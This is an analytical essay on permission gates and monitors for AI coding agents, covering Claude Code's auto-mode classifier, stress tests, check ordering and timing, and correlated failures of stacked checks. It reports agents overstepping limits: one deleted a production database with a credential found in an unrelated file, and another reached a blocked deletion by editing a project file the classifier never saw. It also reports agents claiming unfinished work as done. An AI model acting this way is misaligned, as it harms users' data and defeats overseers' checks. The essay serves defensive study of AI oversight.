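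Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026. It gives a figure of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow interpreters such as Python, which have nearly the same effect. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either about a quarter or about half of active users had a broad rule. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

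Claude Code therefore suspends broad rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. A suspended rule in effect returns *not applicable* instead of *allow*, so the next step decides. The settings file stays the same, so someone who reads only that file cannot tell which commands the classifier reviewed. The current documentation lists more suspended rules than the original design did, including those for starting other agents.

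Anthropic describes its list of broad rules as a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete. Narrow allow rules stay active, and a rule written for a harmless command can also match that command with a destructive argument the rule's author did not expect. An optional setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands, but each command that a rule would have allowed immediately must then wait for a classifier call.

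### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
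| Real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The direction of these changes follows from the design. The second stage receives only actions that the first stage would block, so it can turn a block into a release but never the reverse. Let *m₁* be the share of harmful actions that the first stage misses, and *r* the share of the remaining harmful actions that the second stage releases. The combined miss rate is then

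*m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)r*.

With *m₁* = 0.066 and *m* = 0.17, *r* is about 0.11. By the same reasoning, the second stage upholds about 5% (0.4 ÷ 8.5) of the first stage's false alarms. It therefore releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives and about 11% of the harmful ones. Over 10,000 ordinary calls, false alarms fall from 850 to 40. Without the second stage, the gate would bring back much of the friction that led users to switch off the checks.

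The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

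### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could give a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. It removes tool results because they are the main source of planted instructions. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the agent's command but not the page, and can compare the command with the user's request. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent receives them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

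The classifier performed worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it explanations and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The main drawback of withholding tool results from the classifier is that it often cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the command does not show who owns the job, or whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using nine models and a checking procedure modelled on another coding agent, Qwen Code. Even when the request stated exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel, the checkers missed 60% of the cancellations outside that scope without tool results, compared with 4% with them.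 The experiment did not include planted instructions in the checkers' input, so it does not show how much protection against such instructions a designer would lose by adding tool results.

Anthropic has since found a partial compromise. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the project directly for such work and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. The classifier gets these specific facts without reading the agent's account of them or the text of a web page.

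### How well people perform the same check

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering many routine requests. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests but rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan because they want a different one. The high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most requests are probably harmless.

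To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, and the classifier judged the same commands.

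The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

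The study's testers had no data of their own to lose, and someone responsible for a live database might read more carefully. Each tester faced one obviously dangerous command, so the results do not cover cases where the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic funded and published the study, which favours its own product, and gives no false-alarm rate for the same experiment. Even so, the gap is large enough to be strong evidence that auto mode is safer than habitual clicking. The study is much weaker evidence about careful review, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

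Anthropic's other evidence is weaker or measures something else. Among user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. In an attack test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with the checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing left to block. Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's failures, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

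The decline over a session matters for any gate that can return *ask*, because each additional question can reduce the attention a person gives to the rest. If the office assistant also asked for approval of every internal message, the employee might reach the email to the outside lawyer after 50 routine confirmations. A rule that seems cautious could then make the important approval less reliable.

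### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The requests asked the agent to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. They varied in how precisely they named the target, how many targets they covered and how serious a mistake would be. For each request, the researchers had a list of the targets the agent was permitted to change, and similar but forbidden targets were close by.

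Each task ran in an isolated environment with simulated tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a language model compared each action with the list of permitted targets. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| Route | Out-of-scope actions released | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
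| File edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits reveal a gap between two steps of the gate. When the agent could not find the usual program for deleting stored files, it edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect in the simulation. Claude Code released the edit at step 2, so the classifier never received it. This happened in 49 of the 78 misses on the file-deletion tasks. Ji and colleagues point out that the agent was not trying to evade the check and used the tool it had. Step 2 is designed for projects that contain ordinary code, and the classifier can catch dangerous actions only if they arrive by another route. Neither step therefore covers edits to a project file that controls live operations.

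The 81.0% and 17% figures measure different things. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real work, and a person or a later review had already identified each one as a problem. The stress test deliberately produced many close decisions about scope, and its overall figure includes edits that the classifier never received. Ji and colleagues say that neither their overall rate nor the 70.3% is directly comparable with Anthropic's.

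The permission system still helped the agent complete more of the tasks safely, 32.8% with auto mode compared with 29.7% with the checks off. Most of the gain came from service restarts, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised actions on live systems. These tasks also produced 13 of the 22 false alarms, so the classifier seems to have responded partly to how risky an action looked rather than to whether the user had authorised it.

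Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. These numbers cover only actions that reached the classifier, so the 54% miss rate should be compared with the earlier 70.3%, not the 81.0%. The rate is also unstable. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier missed 10 and then 16.

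Of the three agents' 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke restrictions, such as a limit to the user's own files, that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. When the researchers added the missing restrictions to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. None of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated the tasks with the clearer requests. However, the added restrictions came from the benchmark's answer key, and few users would write such complete instructions.

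The missing restrictions only partly explain why the classifier allowed out-of-scope actions. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and one example it should block is an agent acting on a vague request to cancel a job. Applied strictly, that instruction would have stopped many of the out-of-scope actions, but it would also have stopped permitted actions where the agent had correctly worked out the target.

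Complete instructions did not solve every problem for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, either. Its checker rates both the user's authorisation and the risk of an action. In one run with the restrictions stated, Yang and colleagues found 30 out-of-scope actions that the checker had rated as low authorisation and medium risk. It approved 16 of them, and its explanations usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible. The low stakes outweighed the weak authorisation, which is a precedence problem inside a single component.

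### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. The agent keeps working, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the developer whether to allow the action. If the developer approves it, auto mode resumes.

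How soon this happens depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls on average before reaching 20 false alarms at a rate of 0.4%, but only about 63 at the stress test's rate of 31.9% for actions that reached the classifier. Retries can bring the limit closer, because an agent that retries a blocked command in a slightly different form may be blocked again. A classifier that lacks information about the company's systems can therefore bring back the frequent questions that auto mode was meant to remove.

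In the original design, reaching a limit ended an unattended run, where no developer is available to answer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now continues without running the blocked action. This allows a long task to continue despite a series of false alarms. However, a persistent agent no longer has to stop at the limit, so protection depends on the classifier judging each later attempt correctly.

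Claude Code blocks an action when the classifier returns no verdict, which can distort measurements of the classifier. Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier's usual model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, and misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the harness treated every refusal as a block, so the apparent improvement came entirely from refusals. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

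A classifier that fails to answer can also be hard to notice. If a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code blocks the action but does not count the denial towards either limit or show the usual notification. The agent may then have many actions blocked in a row without those denials returning control to the developer.

### A credential broader than the task

A gate controls which actions an agent attempts, but the system receiving them determines what the agent's credentials permit. In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records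 a 30-hour outage.

The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential failed, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token for this in a file unrelated to the task, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). A summary of Crane's account on bubbles.town adds that the token was created to manage web domains but could also delete production storage. The volume also held the backups. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups.

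Railway accepted the request because the token was valid and had the necessary permissions. Its check had no information about the staging task, and the task's instructions did not limit what the token could do. Anthropic lists searching for other credentials among the actions auto mode should block, but this agent ran in Cursor, so the incident does not show whether Claude Code's classifier would have stopped it.

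A narrower token would have prevented the deletion even if every check on the agent had failed. The equivalent for the office assistant is a database account that can read the invoice table but cannot change anything. If the gate wrongly released a command to delete the table, the database would still reject it.

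## The order and timing of checks

The order of the steps in Claude Code's gate determines whether the classifier receives an action. When a single denial is enough to block an action, the checks reach the same decision in any order, but only if every check examines the same action and finishes before the action takes effect. Real systems often break one of these conditions, either because a filter rewrites text that the next check needs or because the agent acts while a check is still running.

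### Redaction and the permission check

Suppose the office assistant again drafts an email to the outside lawyer, and a filter replaces personal data, including email addresses and account numbers, with placeholders. If the filter runs first on the whole tool call, the permission rule receives a placeholder instead of the recipient's address. Nothing then shows whether the message is leaving the company, so the rule returns *not applicable* or an error. The gate may then stop all mail or send this message without asking the employee, depending on how it treats that result.

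If the permission check runs first, it receives the account number as well as the address. This does little harm if the check is a fixed rule on the company's own server that stores nothing. But if the checker is a language model run by another company, the check itself discloses private data.

The company can avoid this choice by splitting the tool call so that the permission rule gets the sender and recipient, and the filter gets only the text and attachments. A more informative placeholder, such as "outside address", is a weaker solution. The rule could still return *ask*, but it could not apply an exception for the law firm. Human approval should come after redaction, so that the employee approves the text the lawyer will receive.

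### Why SafeHarness checks privileges first

SafeHarness, the four-layer system described earlier, filters incoming text, checks whether the agent has the privilege to make the proposed tool call, verifies that the call is safe, and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the state that the system can return to. Lin and colleagues put the privilege check before the safety verification to avoid running a judging model on calls that the agent isn't allowed to make.

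The same calls go through whichever check runs first, but the order affects the average time per call. If the privilege check runs first, takes time *a* and rejects a share *p* of calls, and the safety verification takes time *b*, the average is *a + (1 − p)b*. In an invented example, the privilege check takes 0.2 milliseconds and rejects 10% of calls, and the judging model that does the safety verification takes 2 seconds. The average is about 1.8 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds in the reverse order.

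The order of checks affects how the system responds to an attack. In SafeHarness's published algorithm, the harness blocks a call that fails the privilege check and moves on to the next step, so the judging model never examines whether planted text caused the call. If it had diagnosed an attack, SafeHarness would have restored an earlier state and restricted the agent's tools.

The paper's prose puts the checkpoint last, after the state has changed, but its algorithm saves one before both checks, at intervals the operator can set. The difference matters because restoring a checkpoint can undo a harmful action only if the checkpoint was saved before that action.

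### Checks that run in parallel with the agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, lets developers attach *input guardrails*, or checks on the user's request. The SDK is separate from OpenAI's Guardrails library, although both call the signal that a check has found a violation a "tripwire". By default, the SDK starts the input check and the agent at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the model may therefore have already used tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) or run tools by the time the check finds a violation.

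The following timeline uses invented values. An employee asks the office assistant to email the customer list to a private address, and the input check takes 900 milliseconds to detect the violation.

| Time | Parallel check | Blocking check | Parallel check, with the email held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Check and model start | Check starts | Check and model start |
| 600 ms | Model proposes the email and the mail tool starts | Check is still running | Model proposes the email and the gate holds it |
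| 700 ms | Mail server accepts the email | Check is still running | Gate is still holding the email |
| 900 ms | Check fires and the run stops, but the email has gone | Check fires and the model never starts | Check fires and the gate discards the email |
| A harmless email would leave at | 700 ms | 1,600 ms | 1,000 ms |

The SDK offers the first two modes. A company would have to build the third itself, for instance by adding a check on the mail tool that waits for the input check's result. This third mode prevents the leak and delays a harmless email by only 300 milliseconds, because the model works on its answer while the input check runs.

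In March 2025, a GitHub user proposed making an agent's first step wait until the check on its input had finished (rach, 2025, *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*). The user gave the example of an agent with access to the file system, which could delete a file before a check against deleting files finished. A maintainer rejected the change three days later, replying that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers could run a check in their own code before starting the agent. The agent starts without waiting to save time, because it has already made progress if the check passes.

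Another user, adeelmc, reported a worse problem in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, saying that tools kept running even after the check had fired and the SDK had raised its error. The evidence was a trace, OpenAI's record of the steps in a run. The report comes from one user of an early version, 0.1.0, so it doesn't establish how common the fault was. But even when the SDK behaves as documented, a developer who receives the error can't assume that the agent has done nothing.

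OpenAI later added a blocking mode. With the setting `runInParallel: false`, the check finishes before the model starts, so a blocked request uses no tokens and runs no tools. Checks still run in parallel by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent would cost or risk too much, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. The example input checks in both guides use the blocking setting, so developers who copy them get blocking checks instead of the default.

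The default of running checks in parallel with the model is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, since a late rejection wastes some tokens but the program can still withhold the answer. An agent with a mail tool, however, may send an email before the check finishes. Parallel checking is also unsuitable for a filter that redacts the request, because the model has already received the original text.

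### Checks that cover only part of an agent chain

Waiting for a check helps only if the check runs. Developers often divide work among several agents that can hand the task to one another. In the SDK, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

Suppose a reception agent passes requests to a mail agent, which hands the task to a third agent that reports back to the employee. An input check attached to the mail agent never runs, because the mail agent isn't first. An output check attached to it doesn't run either, because the third agent writes the final answer. The mail agent therefore sends the email without either check, and the employee might see only "Done".

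OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. A *tool guardrail* attached to an email tool runs on every call, whichever agent makes it. It can run before the call, after it, or both. A check that runs afterwards can hide the tool's result from the model but can't undo the action. If it replaces a delivery confirmation with a rejection message, the agent may conclude that the email failed and send it again.

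Tool guardrails also have gaps. They cover functions the developer has defined as tools, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and changing files. According to a newer version of OpenAI's documentation, they also do not check handoffs from one agent to another. A ban on deleting customer files, written for the company's own file tool, would therefore not apply to shell commands. Li and colleagues found the same gap in three coding agents. The company would also have to write the rule in the shell tool's separate approval function and keep the two versions consistent.

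Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* also describes checks on the user's request, each tool call and its result, and the final output. A check on a tool call can defer the call until it is approved.

### Text that reaches the user before its check ends

Many applications *stream* a model's answer, displaying each piece of text as the model produces it. A check on the complete answer can't finish before the model does, so the application has to delay the text or display it unchecked.

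By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library waits for its output checks to finish before showing the user any text. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that with streaming turned on, the input checks still run first, but the output checks run while the user is already receiving text, so prohibited content may appear briefly before a check flags it. OpenAI's Agents SDK, by contrast, does not wait for its input checks by default.

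Waiting for a full answer before showing any of it can cause a noticeable delay. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* compares 20 requests with and without streaming. The first text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming (0.93 at most) and 3.68 seconds without it (7.42 at most). NVIDIA used a very basic timing script and one model, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Its software checks streamed text in chunks, by default 200 tokens long, so it can stop partway through an answer. But if a problem becomes clear only at the end, the software has already sent the earlier chunks.

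Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends its default mode, which filters text before displaying it, for applications that can't remove content afterwards. A chat window can delete a sentence, although the user may have already read it. Removal is much less useful when another program receives the stream. OpenAI's *Running agents* notes that a program consumes streamed events during the run. If that program copies an answer into emails as the text arrives, a late output check fails in the same way as a late input check.

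### The gap between approval and action

Even a check that finishes in time can be out of date when the agent acts. Someone might edit an attachment after the employee has approved the email but before the agent sends it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that operate web pages. Let *s_c* be the state at the time of the check and *s_u* the state at the time of use. An action *a* is vulnerable if

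*s_c ≠ s_u* and *Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)*,

where *Bind(a, s)* is the actual thing that the action refers to in state *s*. For example, the office assistant might have approval to write to a mailing list called "project partners". If someone then adds an outside member, the recipient field still contains the same name, but the email goes to a different set of people. A change to an unrelated file would meet only the first condition and would do no harm.

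This problem can arise in many tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messages and office work. In 56 of them, one step read information and a later step depended on that information being unchanged. The study then combined three defences: rewriting the user's request, detecting risky pairs of tool calls, and fusing such pairs into one operation so that the model does not have to reason between them. In one test, fusing the tools shortened the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. All three defences together reduced the share of executed runs containing the vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The improvement was small partly because the detector found only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. Research on the problem is still sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey published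 in July, lists only this study and the one by Jiang and colleagues.

Jiang and colleagues add a check immediately before the action. While the model plans its next step, software records relevant changes to the web page. If it has recorded any by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from about 10 seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds, and adds less than 0.05 seconds per step. In tests on one agent, the check prevented every failure in 14 cases with 10 runs each, whereas a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The check can also interrupt work unnecessarily when it detects a harmless change, such as a new advertisement.

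Waiting for a person can widen the gap to hours. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the Agents SDK pauses a run, stores its state and resumes it after a decision, even if the server has shut down. In its example, the reviewer sees the tool's name and arguments. An optional setting, `alwaysApprove`, extends the approval to every later call of the same tool in that run. An employee who uses it for the email to the accountant also approves any later email to anyone else.

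The SDK can also continue with some pending calls while others wait. Suppose the agent proposes one call to send an invoice and another to mark it as sent. If the employee approves only the second, the company's records will show an unsent invoice as sent. Calls that depend on each other therefore need joint approval.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of university course slides, ties each approval to one exact action. Applied to the office assistant, the procedure is as follows:

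1. The software prepares the complete action, including the recipients, text and attachments, and lists the conditions on which it depends.
2. It calculates a *digest*, a short code that changes if any of this content changes.
3. The employee's approval records the digest, the employee's identity, an expiry time and a number that can be used only once. In the slides, an approval lasts 15 minutes.
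4. Just before sending, the software compares the digests, checks the expiry time and marks the number as used. It also checks the conditions again, for example by looking up the mailing list's current members.
5. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request for approval.

The single-use number prevents one approval from releasing the same email twice. The system must also check the conditions a second time, because a digest of the arguments would not change when someone joins the mailing list. A short gap remains between this recheck and sending the email. For mailing lists, the company could close the gap by replacing the list with its members' addresses before approval. Operating systems do something similar when they keep a reference to a particular file instead of looking up its name again.

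### Claimed and confirmed progress in StateGate

In a long task, a check can also run too early because the agent has reported a step as finished when it isn't. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) records the progress an agent claims separately from the progress the harness accepts. The agent writes the record of claimed progress, but only the *orchestrator*, the program that starts each stage, can change the record of accepted progress.

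The orchestrator gives the agent only the instructions and tools for the current stage. When the agent finishes, a validator inspects the files on disk instead of relying on the agent's report. If the required files are there, the orchestrator records the stage as complete and starts the next one. Otherwise, it gives the agent a list of what is missing and repeats the stage. After a fixed number of failed retries, it stops the run.

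Huang and colleagues compared four designs on one software audit, in which the agent had to convert compiled program files into readable code and find a hidden login flaw.

| Design | Time | Readable files produced | Files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 34.7 min | 6 | 6 | No |
| Workflow divided into stages | 55.1 min | 0 | 0 | No |
| Stages with gates, but completion of the work within each stage based on the agent's report | 79.8 min | 25,232 | 19 | No |
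| StateGate | 66.5 min | 178 | 178 | Yes |

The third design failed even though it had gates, which suggests that a gate's source of evidence matters as much as its position. However, the comparison covers only one task, with one result for each design. StateGate's 100% analysis rate also reflects the fact that it produced far fewer files.

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical compliance rate of *(1 − δ)^m*, where *m* is the number of required steps and *δ* is the probability of error in each judgement. This equals 1 only if the validator never makes a mistake. With an error probability of 1% and 20 steps, it falls to about 82%. Even a perfect validator can only block the run from continuing, and can't make the agent complete a stage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not improve the agent's reasoning, so an analysis file can exist and still be wrong.

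The validator itself needs testing. StateGate damages simulated files to check that the corresponding gate reports an error, which exposes gates that would pass anything.

### Which actions justify a blocking check

A blocking check delays every action, while a parallel check allows harm only when an action it would have stopped takes effect before the check finishes. Let *h* be the probability of this for one action, *L* the resulting irreversible loss, and *w* the cost of waiting. Blocking is worthwhile when *hL > w*. Suppose one email in 10,000 would cause an irreversible loss of $5,000 before a parallel check could stop it. The expected loss is 50 cents per email, which is probably more than the cost of waiting one second. For a change to a private draft, *L* is close to zero because the employee can undo it.

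UT Austin classifies actions by their consequences and by whether they can be undone. The middle column below gives its recommended controls, and the last column applies them to the timing of the office assistant's checks.

| Action | Recommended control | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | Automatic, with limited credentials | Fixed permission rule first, slower checks in parallel |
| Editing a private draft | Automatic, with a record of changes | Parallel |
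| Putting a file in a shared staging area | Notify people | Parallel, if the software can remove the file before anyone uses it |
| Sending an outside email | Human approval of the exact message | Blocking, with a recheck before sending |
| Deleting customer records | Approval by two people, or an emergency procedure | Blocking, with a recheck before deletion |

The company has to classify a call by its effect, since the tool's name can be misleading. Opening a web page looks like reading, but the request can carry private data in the page's address. Reading a message from outside also needs a blocking filter, because the model's exposure to a planted instruction can't be undone.

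For most other work, the company can start the slow checks immediately and hold only the calls that need a finished verdict, as in the last column of the timeline. If a reviewer doesn't respond in time about a sensitive action, OpenAI advises failing closed. The held email then stays unsent, and the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

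## Whether stacked checks fail independently

A harmful action can get through even when every check runs at the right moment on the right text, because all of the checks can miss it. Designers add checks hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much each added check helps depends on whether the checks err on different actions.

### The multiplication argument

Suppose three checks examine the office assistant's outgoing mail, any one of them can block a message, and each misses 10% of harmful messages. If the checks fail independently, the joint miss rate is the product of their miss rates:

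*M = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*

With these numbers, *M* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so one harmful message in 1,000 gets through. False alarms go the other way, because a single mistaken denial stops a harmless message. If check *i* stops a share *fᵢ* of harmless messages, it passes 1 − *fᵢ*, and the false-alarm rate of independent checks is one minus the product of their pass rates:

*F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)*

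At 2% each, three checks stop 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of harmless messages. Six such checks would miss only one harmful message in a million, but they would stop 11.4% of harmless ones. (The formulas don't fit Claude Code's two-stage classifier, whose second stage can only release what the first would block.)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same product and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The recommendation is common. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, calls for multiple independent controls, each covering the failures of the others.

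Independence is a demanding condition because the second check must be just as likely to miss a harmful action that the first check missed as one that the first check caught. If each check misses 10% of harmful actions and they fail independently, both miss 1%. If the second check instead misses half of the actions that the first one missed, both miss 5%.

The correlation *φ* between the two checks' misses measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same actions. For two checks,

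*M = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))*.

When two checks each have a 10% miss rate and *φ* = 0.4, *M* is 4.6%. The same correlation would slightly reduce false alarms, because checks that stop the same harmless messages stop fewer in total. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) measured this effect in two steps that each fail 5% of the time. Compared with independence, their correlation made it 15% less likely that at least one step would fail, but 6.7 times as likely that both would. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) likewise states that assuming independence is cautious when any single failure breaks the system, but too optimistic when the system breaks only if everything fails.

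### Common causes and independently written programs

The multiplication argument comes from hardware, where redundant parts often wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the argument does not automatically hold for software, whose faults come from design. Even in hardware, one cause, such as a flood or a bad repair procedure, can disable several parts at once, which reliability engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

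The US nuclear regulator estimates its frequency from plant records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the usual measure, the *alpha factor*. In a group of *m* redundant parts, it is the share of failure events in which exactly *k* parts fail from the same cause:

*α_k = n_k ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)*

For pairs of motor-driven pumps, the common-cause share *α₂* is about 1.1%. If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million demands. A 1% common-cause share raises this to about once in 100,000. The share also varies by cause, and is 3.5% for these pumps when the cause is environmental. Recorded common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, which makes the share harder to estimate.

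*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test for software. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

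Some programmers made the same subtle mistake. Four, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson stress that they tested one small application, and that several versions used together might still be more reliable than one.

AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

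In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

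### One rule layer and four model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication argument on five checks for agent actions, using 1,119 proposed actions labelled *allow*, *warn* or *block*. (This study is separate from the permission-checking experiment by Yang, Zhou and colleagues.) One check is a rule layer of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, Yang's own control system. The other four are general language models used as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each check receives the proposed action and returns *allow*, *warn*, *block* or *review*, which refers the action to a person for a decision.

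A miss is possible only on the 560 actions labelled *block*. The table counts *review* as a catch.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying miss rates works well for the rule layer and a judge, but it understates the two judges' joint misses almost fivefold. Opus missed 29 (49%) of the 59 harmful actions that Haiku missed. At least one judge failed on 89 actions, and both failed on 33% of those. The comparable share for pumps is about 1%. That comparison is loose because the judges fail much more often than pumps do, but if the judges failed independently, their share would be only about 6%.

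This is plausibly because the rule layer matches patterns in the text while the judges interpret what an action would do, so different cases are hard for each. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the general point that diverse barriers can support independence but do not guarantee it.

### Counting equivalent layers

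Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent checks that would produce the same result. Let *g* be the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. Then

*n = ln M ÷ ln g*.

Haiku and Opus both miss 59 of 560 actions, so *g* = 0.105. Their joint miss rate is 29 ÷ 560 = 0.052, and

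*n* = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 = 1.32.

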